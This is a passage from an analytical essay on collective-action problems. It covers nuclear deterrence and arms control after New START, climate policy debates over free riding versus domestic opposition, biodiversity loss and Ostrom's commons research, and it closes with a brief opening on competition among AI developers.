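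Brinkmanship is closer to the game of chicken. A leader who would never choose nuclear war may still make it more likely, hoping the other side will back down. Russia has made thinly veiled nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, using drones and missiles in ways they never had against each other, with nuclear threats in the background. A reputation for recklessness can help a government in such a contest, so it may not want to look cooperative.

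Premise 3 also applies unevenly to the nuclear danger. No country can remove a rival's weapons, but each nuclear power can make a mistaken launch less likely by taking its own missiles off high alert. Rendall (2022) notes in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that governments have not taken even that step. Countries without nuclear weapons can do much less to protect themselves, although the famine after a large war would reach them too.

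### Skill, luck and the peace since 1945

*Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (2025) observes that supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament both say their aim is survival. They disagree about which policy provides it. The case for deterrence starts from the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades and went through severe crises over Berlin and Cuba without going to war with each other. The strategy scholars Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman took this record as evidence that deterrence is reliable. The mechanism is also plausible, since even a very aggressive leader can foresee losing his own capital city.

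The long peace is weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appears. Rendall notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two per century in modern times. If they came at random at that rate, 81 years without one would happen about one time in five. Trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars may also have helped keep the peace.

Rendall argues that good management and good luck have both helped to prevent nuclear war. When a plane lands safely, the pilot and engineers deserve most of the credit, but planes occasionally crash, so every safe landing also owes something to luck. A single failure of nuclear deterrence could kill billions of people, so deterrence would need a much better safety record than any real airline has.

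On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, displayed what looked like a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes and the president's airborne command post took off before officers had fully established that the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Defenders of deterrence can say that the safeguards worked, since the officers checked the warning against independent sensors. But the alarm also came at a fairly calm moment. In the model of a first strike, a false alarm raises p, and p was already high during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The same mistake would have been much more dangerous then, and it was only by chance that it happened in 1979 instead.

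### How the risk accumulates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, whereas people run a transition risk once, while passing through a change. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk. If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one war in t years is

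1 − (1 − p)^t

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of war within 30 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Chance of no war from 1945 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 99% | 44% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% | 8% |

Even a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war gives a 26 per cent chance of war within 30 years and a 63 per cent chance within a century.

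The last column shows one reason no one knows the true rate. Eighty-one years without nuclear war count against a yearly risk of 3 per cent, but they are unsurprising at 1 per cent or lower. The rate must also have varied a great deal, since the danger was far greater in October 1962 than in most other months. Governments keep many false alarms secret, and nobody can say how close the known ones came to causing a war.

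Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably nearer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million. That covers a wide range, since the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 10,000, which would mean only a 1 per cent chance of war in a century. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.05 per cent a year. That is lower than 1 in 100, but it excludes smaller wars.

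Rendall concludes from this arithmetic that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. The conclusion holds only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and then shrinks by a fiftieth of its value every year, the total chance of war never rises above about 39 per cent, however long the weapons exist. Rendall accepts that political or technical change could reduce the risk, and mentions that war between western European countries has become almost unthinkable. The calculation therefore gives even people who doubt that war is inevitable a strong reason to reduce the yearly risk.

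### A bargain at later generations' expense

Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used for fossil fuels. Its benefits come immediately and include status and, many people believe, a lower risk of conventional war. Much of the expected harm falls on people who will live later. Even if the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president with a four-year term has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before one happens.

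Nuclear deterrence can benefit one generation and still do more harm than good over many. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight two wars a century, each killing 50 million people, and that deterrence prevents all of these wars. It then saves an average of 1 million lives a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, close to the worst of the famine estimates. Deterrence saves lives overall only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000.

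If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent, such a war would kill 5 million people a year on average, five times as many as deterrence saves. Yet people alive at any given time would have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 30 years, whereas without the weapons they would have only about a 55 per cent chance of avoiding a great-power war. If they think mainly of themselves, they may well prefer to keep the weapons, and so may their children. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has considered the possibility that deterrence does more good than harm. In this example, whether it does depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war, which nobody can measure.

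Opinion surveys complicate the idea that people knowingly pass the risk on to their descendants. In 2018, Americans put their own chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at nearly 50 per cent, so they do not seem to have expected only later generations to suffer. Rendall accepts that few people consciously make the gamble. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

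Some of the survey findings also count against premise 5. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are more likely to want to keep nuclear weapons. Americans and Russians tend to favor multilateral disarmament but doubt that it is feasible, largely because they expect other countries to obstruct it. For these people, fear of nuclear attack strengthens the case for a national deterrent.

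The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener uses the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for a related failure, the neglect of extremely rare and extremely large catastrophes. In the tragedy of the commons, herders can see their shared pasture wearing out, but none has enough reason to stop grazing it. People neglect rare catastrophes because they lack recent experience to alarm them and struggle to grasp the scale. In one experiment that Rendall cites, people judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large.

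Wiener's idea exposes a gap in premise 2. A world government could end free riding by making every country pay its share, but its officials could neglect a rare catastrophe as easily as national officials do. To avoid this, they would have to keep preparing for something they had never experienced and justify the expense every year to people who saw no result.

### How the bomb became hard to give up

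*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends Rendall's argument back to the 1940s to explain how states came to depend on nuclear weapons. "Macrosecuritisation" means presenting a danger as a threat to the survival of a group larger than a nation, here humanity. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. But President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the bomb. By the time most people recognised the threat, states had organised their defences around it. Deterrence then survived because it seemed to make major wars rarer, even though its failure would bring a far worse war.

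The article treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. While a technology is new, society could control it fairly easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and institutions depend on the technology that it is hard to control. The political scientist Florian Rabitz describes a similar trap for international regulation. Uncertainty makes cooperation over new technologies very difficult at first. This difficulty eases with time, but by then dependence on the technology hinders cooperation.

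The history of the bomb fits the first half of the dilemma less well than the second. The people who set the world on the path to nuclear weapons understood from the beginning that it could end in catastrophe, according to Mian and Pelopidas (2022). They cite a memorandum of 25 April 1945 in which Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, briefed Truman on the nearly finished bomb. Two months later, the Franck Report predicted an arms race. These warnings make it harder to blame the arms race on ignorance alone, though they do not show a consensus, and nobody in 1945 had enough bombs to destroy civilisation. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb however well he understood the danger, because the United States already had one.

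There is better evidence that countries later came to depend on nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to protect many allies with its arsenal. As doubts about that promise have grown, Europeans have discussed relying on French and British weapons, and people in South Korea and Japan have talked about building their own. "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," President Donald Trump said in November 2026. If Washington gave up its weapons without offering its allies some other protection, the number of nuclear-armed states might rise.

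### Arms control before and after New START

States have nevertheless given up many nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. South Africa dismantled the few bombs it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons on their territory. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and regions including Latin America and Africa have declared themselves free of them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty moved its members' nuclear tests underground, which greatly reduced fallout.

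From 1972, a series of agreements also limited the American and Soviet arsenals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a category of missiles, and START I, signed in 1991, required large cuts in long-range weapons. Evidently, states can reduce their arsenals while still depending on deterrence. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, argued that a small deterrent should be as stable as a large one, and that most people who trust deterrence should want deep cuts even if it is less stable. A small arsenal would also do less damage if deterrence failed, though it would have to be secure enough not to tempt an attacker.

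The last of these agreements, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States and Russia now have no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, although both sides said they would keep to the limits.

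President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and called for a better treaty that would include China. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, citing China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Experts expect it to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, including those in storage. Russia says that if China takes part, Britain and France should too.

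A treaty among three powers is harder to design than one between two. Two rivals can settle on equal arsenals, but with a third it is unclear what equality would mean. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants as many as the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads.

Talks to address this have barely begun. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces, and a day later the Kremlin said both sides recognised the need to start negotiating quickly. Six months later there was still no dialogue on arms control, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control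 Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and would not force anyone to comply.

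Reagan and Gorbachev had issued the same sentence in Geneva in 1985, and two years later they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Mint credits their declaration with helping to make that treaty and START I possible. The declaration may have helped, but Gorbachev also faced a failing economy, deeply feared nuclear war and was willing to make large concessions. In 2026 three governments have endorsed his words about the danger, but Beijing still refuses to join the next treaty, as Washington wants it to.

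## Climate change and biodiversity loss: free riding, distribution and local commons

Unlike a leader who starts a nuclear war, a government that keeps a coal plant running suffers little of the harm, since most of it falls on people abroad or not yet born. Economists therefore usually explain slow progress on climate change as free riding. Some political scientists reply that governments rarely watch each other closely enough for this explanation to hold, and that the main conflict is between winners and losers from climate policy within each country. Biodiversity loss is harder to classify because it consists of many separate losses with different causes.

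### Free riding and the price of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Only the total counts, so cutting emissions is an aggregate-effort good. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, use a version of the standard model in which countries differ only in population. Each person in country i receives

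b(A) − c(a_i)

where A is the total cut in emissions by all countries, b(A) is what that cut is worth to one person, a_i is the cut per person in country i, and c(a_i) is its cost. A government that cares only about its own people keeps cutting until one more tonne costs as much as it is worth to them:

c′(a_i) = P_i × b′(A)

Here P_i is the country's population and b′(A) is the value of one more tonne to one person. The government can reach this point by charging a carbon price equal to the right-hand side on each tonne emitted. A government that cared equally about everyone would use the world's population instead of P_i.

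If each tonne of emissions does $200 of harm, spread evenly over humanity, the right price is $200 everywhere. But India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would choose $36 if it counted only the harm to Indians. The United States, with 4 per cent, would choose $8, and Sweden about 26 cents. In this model, free riders do too little rather than nothing, and small countries do the least. Letting countries form a coalition barely helps, because at most two join, usually the two largest.

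### The fight at home

The main challenge to the free-riding account comes from the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; final version 2020), they reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found little evidence for the account given its influence. In their view, governments adopt climate policies whether or not other countries do, and with or without a treaty to stop free riding. They argued in BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* that thirty years of climate diplomacy have paid too much attention to cheats.

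Several cases fit their view. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before governments had signed the United Nations climate convention. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later. Other countries' policies had not changed much in that time, but Australia had elected a government that campaigned against the "carbon tax".

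Climate policy creates losers who know who they are. A coal company may lose its whole business, while each person who benefits from a cooler climate gains a little, much of it later. The British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* notes that fossil-fuel producers can pass transition costs on to consumers or lobby to stop the policy. Kemp goes further and attributes the delay in cutting emissions primarily to the fossil-fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it.

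Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery (2023) found statistical support for the role of industry in a study of carbon prices between 1990 and 2012. Places that got more of their electricity from coal, or had more industry, were less likely to introduce a carbon price, and when they did, they set it lower. In the model above, a country where cuts are expensive should make fewer of them, but its price should still equal the harm to its own people, so high costs alone would not explain this pattern. A lower price suggests that the government gave extra weight to those who would pay it. In a survey that Schmidt and colleagues cite, experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC also ranked opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy, and rated free riding as very important less often than most other options.

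Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. Aklin and Mildenberger assumed that if free riding were the problem, governments would do nothing without an agreement and would match one another's policies. Standard models imply neither. Under the carbon price formula, every government has some reason to cut emissions alone. If each further tonne cut is also worth less than the one before, a government should respond to foreign cuts by cutting slightly less itself, not by matching them. The Nordic carbon taxes therefore don't refute the model, although their size is a problem for it.

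Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about what the models imply, but their point also weakens a common argument for the free-riding account. If governments influenced by coal companies would adopt weak policies just as free riders would, decades of weak policy are not evidence for either explanation.

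### Tests that could separate the two accounts

Country size offers a better test, because only the free-riding account predicts higher carbon prices in more populous countries. Schmidt and colleagues compared population with each country's average carbon price across all its emissions in 2020, allowing for differences in income and expected climate damage, and found no effect. Sweden taxes carbon at more than $100 a tonne, though free riding implies it should charge almost nothing, and the much more populous United States has no national carbon price.

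Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, found the opposite in the pledges that governments made for the 2015 Paris climate conference. Small nations pledged much less than large ones relative to their income. The two findings may differ because one is based on carbon prices and the other on pledges. Carbon prices leave out subsidies and regulations, on which the United States has relied more. Pledges cover every kind of policy, but unlike a carbon price, a pledge is not an actual policy, and a government can make one without intending to keep it. The size test is therefore evidence against free riding, but it is not conclusive.

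Another test is how governments react to one another.

| Account | If other countries do more, a government | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple free riding | does slightly less | its own cuts now achieve less |
| Reciprocity | does more | it was waiting for the others |
| Learning | does more | their example suggests that the policy pays |
| Domestic conflict | carries on as before | the groups that fight over its policy don't base their positions on what other countries do |

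Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, counted the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024. Countries were more likely to pass one after a year in which others had passed many. Their environmental policies also became stricter together. A common cause, such as cheaper solar panels, could produce the same pattern. Melnick allowed for a separate trend in each country but still presents the results as correlations.

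American presidential elections provide a sharper test because they suddenly changed what other governments could expect from a very large emitter. If free riding dominated, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, to make up for American inaction, and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. Melnick found no clear change in 2016. After Biden's victory, a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance was about 12 per cent. The comparison covered roughly four years on either side of the election, with the most weight on the months closest to it. Those years included the pandemic and a round of new pledges under the Paris Agreement, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Still, there is no sign that other countries did less because they expected the United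 States to do more.

Melnick attributes the pattern to learning. Suppose a cleaner electricity grid would cost a government 10 and bring it 20 if the technology works well and nothing otherwise. If the government thinks success is 40 per cent likely, the grid is worth 8 on average and the government doesn't build it. If a neighbour's investment persuades the government that success is 60 per cent likely, the grid is worth 12 and the government builds it. The neighbour's emissions cuts also make further cuts slightly less valuable, so the temptation to free ride remains. In Melnick's model, learning outweighs that temptation when governments are optimistic enough about green policy compared with the risk of investing in it. The abstract of *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* reports a similar effect, in which one country's carbon price makes a neighbour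 several percentage points more likely to adopt one.

These findings are also a problem for the purely domestic account, in which other countries' policies shouldn't matter. Before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever anyone else did, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It kept the first promise and never adopted the higher target. In this case, European politics was enough to produce the cheaper 20 per cent cut, but the more expensive 30 per cent cut depended on other countries.

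Free riding and domestic conflict can also reinforce each other. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that put no limits on developing countries. Senators from coal states might have opposed a treaty anyway, but the complaint that other countries would not do their share persuaded everyone else who voted. The British Academy lists concentrated costs for fossil-fuel producers among the reasons the world is stuck in a collective action problem. Premise 2 therefore describes part of the climate problem, but a treaty that ended free riding would still have to overcome opposition from coal companies in each country.

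### Ten years of the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, which should be stronger than the last. Governments face no penalty for missing their pledges. *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) reports that negotiators expected transparency, peer pressure and broad participation to deepen cooperation over time. It finds that after ten years the institutions mostly work, but gaps in ambition, fairness and results persist.

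When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C by the end of the century. It now projects 2.8°C under current policies. Not all of this improvement is due to the agreement, because clean energy became much cheaper over the same years. Emissions have also kept rising, and reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than the year before.

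*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* estimates that the Paris pledges, if governments keep them, would reduce emissions by 12 to 24 per cent in 2030 and by 38 to 54 per cent in 2050, compared with earlier projections. The rest of the world has pledged a reduction 2.5 to 10.8 times as large as that of the United States. The paper presents this ratio as a sign that American pledges lead other countries to make their own, but the United States produces roughly an eighth of global emissions, so the ratio would be about 7 if every country promised to cut by the same proportion. At 2.5, the other countries would be promising much less than their share. The ratio also cannot show what they would have pledged if the United States had pledged nothing.

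Many countries would have to expand their climate policies substantially to meet the targets they have pledged, according to the NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies*. States that produce oil and gas tend either not to raise their targets or to set new ones that their current policies would already more than meet. The distributive account would predict this, since such a target may please foreign governments without hurting a powerful industry.

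Players also promised more than they gave in a laboratory version of the agreement, although none had a fossil-fuel industry to protect. Some players could review one another's pledges and shame those who fell short. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that they promised more than players without the review but gave barely more. Barrett told the magazine that the players wanted some assurance that others would contribute. So a gap between pledges and policies doesn't show which account is right.

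Recent events are just as ambiguous. In January 2025 Trump ordered a second American withdrawal from the agreement. Eight months later China promised for the first time to reduce its total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. A government that acted only when Washington did would not have made this promise, but the target was modest, and China had its own reasons for moving to clean energy, including a huge export industry. *NDCs 3.0* (2025), an analysis by the American climate policy centre C2ES, found that the pledges submitted by August 2025 followed up inconsistently on the collective goals governments had set in 2023.

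At the COP30 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Oil exporters were among those who opposed it, and the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. Free riding is a poor description of the exporters' position, because a free rider wants everyone else to cut emissions, whereas an oil exporter loses customers when they do. A country that would be worse off even if every country cooperated is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance that others will act would only worry it more.

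### How cheap clean energy changes the payoffs

In the earlier model of 100 countries, acting costs a country 1 and brings it 0.05 in climate benefits, so a country acts alone only if the cost is below 0.05. Climate policy fit this model when clean power was expensive, but the International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 per cent of the renewable capacity added in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Replacing coal also reduces local air pollution. If savings on fuel and health care bring the net cost down to 0.03, each country gains 0.02 by acting, whatever the others do, and no longer has a reason to free ride.

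The incentive to free ride disappears only for some emissions. Coal plants that are already paid for can be cheaper to run than new solar farms are to build. Steel, cement, aviation and cattle farming have no equally cheap substitutes. Free riders also benefit when other countries burn less oil, because its price falls and they can afford to burn more.

Cheap clean energy should make domestic conflict more important relative to free riding by other countries. Once a country as a whole would gain from closing its coal mines, free riding can no longer explain why it keeps them open, but opposition from miners and mine owners still can. Makers of batteries and solar panels also start to lobby for the other side. A government that wants faster emissions cuts may then achieve more by compensating a mining region than by waiting for a stronger treaty.

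### Why biodiversity loss is several problems

A tonne of carbon dioxide cut in Norway makes up for a tonne emitted in Peru, but protecting a Norwegian forest does not make up for losing a Peruvian one, because the two contain different species. The 2019 IPBES assessment found that since 1970 changes in land use have done the most damage to nature on land and fishing has done the most at sea, followed by climate change, pollution and invasive species. These causes do not all pose the same cooperation problem.

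Some losses stay largely within one country. If farmers drain a wetland or kill the insects that pollinate their crops, their country suffers much of the harm and can prevent it without help from others, so Premise 3 is false in such cases. Governments often fail to prevent these losses anyway, because the farmers who gain have more influence than the people who lose. In the open ocean, by contrast, several countries' fleets can catch the same tuna, and any fish that one fleet leaves behind may end up in another's nets. This is close to the herders' shared pasture, and no country can solve it alone.

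Tropical forests are a third kind of case. Suppose a country gains 10 by clearing a forest for cattle and loses 4 in clean water and fertile soil, while the rest of the world loses 12 in species and stored carbon. The country clears the forest because it is 6 better off, but humanity as a whole is 6 worse off. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the other countries have no such forest to lose and the forest country has no reason to want a joint ban. If the others paid it between 6 and 12 to keep the forest, everyone would gain. But the loss of 12 may be spread over 100 countries. Each would then gain only 0.12 from saving the forest, so each would rather free ride on the others' payments.

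In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, one of the most species-rich places on Earth, in the ground if other countries and donors paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from drilling. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, much as free riding would lead us to expect, and the government allowed drilling. Ten years later about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, changing the policy without any payment.

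Brazil launched a larger scheme at Belém, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which would invest money from governments and private lenders and pay countries for standing forest. Governments pledged about $6.7 billion of the $25 billion Brazil had hoped to raise from them. Norway offered the most, $3 billion, on condition that others contributed enough. Norway's condition is an exception to Aklin and Mildenberger's claim that governments rarely make their policies depend on what others do, though it concerns money for forests abroad, not emissions cuts at home.

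### Ostrom and the local commons

People who share a resource can manage it for generations without privatising it or handing it to the state. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected cases of this in pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. One case in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. A rule dating from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Winter hay therefore limits the herd, and anyone can count a neighbour's cows. An official could fine those who broke the rule and keep half of the money, which gave him a reason to check for violations.

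Ostrom compared lasting institutions like this with ones that had failed, and identified eight conditions that the successful ones tended to meet:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated offences.
- Users have a cheap way to settle disputes.
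- The government respects their right to organise.
- Where the resource is part of something larger, local bodies fit into wider ones.

An experiment with Colombian fishers shows how well people can manage a shared resource when they meet some of these conditions. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, had 256 fishers from four Caribbean communities play a fishing game in groups of four whose members could talk to one another. Each group began with 50 fish and earned real money for its catch. After six rounds, some groups faced a climate event that made small stocks recover slowly. If they left 28 to 34 fish, the stock grew by 10 each round, but if they left 27, it grew by only 1. Some of the other groups knew the event had a 50 per cent chance of happening, while others knew only that the chance was between 10 and 90 per cent.

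The fishers caught less when they faced the threshold or the possibility of one, and cooperation did not break down. Rocha and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty matters more for policy than finding out exactly where tipping points lie. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the fishers always knew that the threshold was at 28 fish and were unsure only whether it would apply. In Barrett's theory, cooperation fails when people don't know where the threshold is, which the experiment didn't test. The fishers probably also found it easier to cooperate because they could talk and their groups were small.

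Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and about 15,000 people. The atmosphere has more than 8 billion users, nobody can keep them out, and most will never meet. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which Ostrom wrote with four colleagues, adds that villages can learn from each other's mistakes, but there is only one globe to experiment with. Some of Ostrom's conditions can still apply to states. There are fewer than 200 of them, satellites can monitor forests and large sources of methane, and governments meet every year. Penalties and boundaries are harder, because no official can fine the United States and no country can stop another from using the atmosphere.

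Carattini (2017) surveys evidence that local social norms also affect contributions to global goods, and concludes that some people may cooperate in global dilemmas if others do, as they do in local ones. It matters whether they can see what others do. They can see a neighbour's solar panels from the street, for example, but not the insulation. Ostrom recommended a "polycentric" approach to climate change, in which cities, regions and countries act without waiting for a single global agreement. This can bring forward many useful cuts, especially those with local benefits, but someone still has to make the expensive cuts that mainly benefit people elsewhere.

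Ostrom's findings are more directly useful for biodiversity than for climate change, because many forests and fisheries are local. Good local rules won't be enough if outsiders take the timber or a government doesn't recognise the villagers' rights, but the villagers may then need a fair court more than international negotiations.

### The Kunming-Montreal targets

The main global agreement is the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which governments adopted in December 2022. It has 23 targets for 2030. The best known is to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 30 per cent of its seas. Governments also promised to restore 30 per cent of damaged ecosystems and to reduce subsidies that harm nature by at least $500 billion a year. They had set 20 targets in 2010 and fully met none of them by 2020.

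Protected areas covered 17.6 per cent of land and 8.4 per cent of the sea by 2024, according to that year's *Protected Planet Report*. Meeting the target for the sea would require more than tripling that coverage, and designating an area doesn't by itself stop people from fishing there. Only 44 of the 196 parties had submitted new national plans by the end of the biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. The High Seas Treaty, which came into force in January 2026, may make progress at sea easier because it allows its members to create protected areas in waters that belong to no country.

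The finance target is $200 billion a year from all sources by 2030. Within that total, rich countries were to provide poorer ones with at least $20 billion a year by 2025 and $30 billion by 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted $15.4 billion in public development finance for biodiversity in 2022. The talks in Cali ran out of time before governments agreed on how to raise the money, and they adopted a plan only at a further meeting in Rome in February 2025. They did not decide whether to create the new fund that many developing countries want. The United States has never joined the biodiversity convention, so it has no obligation to pay.

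The framework has the same weakness as the Paris Agreement, since it sets global goals and lets each government decide what to contribute. The 30 per cent targets apply to the whole planet, so a country can hope that others will protect more. The subsidy target differs because a government that stops paying farmers to drain wetlands or fishing fleets to overfish saves money and protects its own resources even if no other country cooperates. Free riding can explain why rich countries pay too little for forests abroad, but domestic lobbies better explain harmful subsidies.

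Climate change therefore fits fairly well with the claim that these threats share a common structure, although free riding is only one of the obstacles. Biodiversity loss as a whole does not fit it. Ocean fisheries are a true commons, and paying to protect tropical forests provides a global public good, but much habitat is lost because individual governments favor the people who clear it.

### Who is "humanity"?

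Some critics reject the word "humanity" because it suggests that everyone caused the danger and faces it together. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote in *The Climate of History* (2009) that the climate crisis offers no lifeboats for the rich. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that the rich will have lifeboats for the foreseeable future, and that a small minority built the fossil economy without asking anyone else. The economist Lucas Chancel, who assigned companies' emissions partly to their investors, estimated that the top tenth of emitters produced 48 per cent of the world's emissions in 2019 and the bottom half 12 per cent. Much tropical deforestation is also for beef, soya and palm oil sold to better-off consumers, many of them abroad.

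The objection seriously weakens premise 5. A farmer in Chad who hears that "we" must all make sacrifices to save the climate can reasonably ask who "we" are. Blaming humanity in general also protects the companies that Kemp considers mainly responsible for the delay. And if rich people can avoid much of the harm by buying air conditioning, insurance and imported food, the danger gives them less reason to cooperate than it gives the poor.

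The usual reply is that unequal responsibility affects who should pay, not whether countries need to cooperate. The UN climate convention has recognised "common but differentiated responsibilities" since 1992. Emissions figures also support this reply. The United States and the European Union have produced about a third of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, but they now produce less than a fifth of the world's greenhouse gases each year. If both stopped emitting tomorrow, the climate would keep warming. China alone emits more each year than the two combined, and much of the growth in energy use will come from countries that did little to cause the problem. Those countries have a strong claim to help with the cost, but nobody can stabilise the climate without them.

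Fairness may also affect whether cooperation works. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, modelled 40 rich and 160 poor countries that copy countries that are doing well and worry less about catastrophe as more groups meet their targets. Cooperation still settled at a high level, with about 83 per cent of rich countries and 78 per cent of poor ones contributing. The outcome depended heavily on how quickly the rich countries' worry faded and hardly at all on how quickly the poor countries' did. When countries copied only others of similar wealth, the rich still contributed, but only about 25 per cent of poor countries did.

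The model assumes that countries copy success, so its percentages are not forecasts. But its results suggest that the critics and the defenders of "humanity" can both be partly right. Rich countries can have most of the influence over whether cooperation survives, even though poor ones make up most of the countries whose cooperation the world needs. A climate treaty that required the same sacrifice from every country would repeat the mistake of the laboratory groups in which rich players expected poor ones to match their payments.

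## Advanced AI: when rivals race and when they hold back

Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI systems, so an agreement to slow down would need far fewer participants than a climate treaty. But each participant might have to give up much more. Researchers who model this competition disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and in some models pausing is best even if the rival races.

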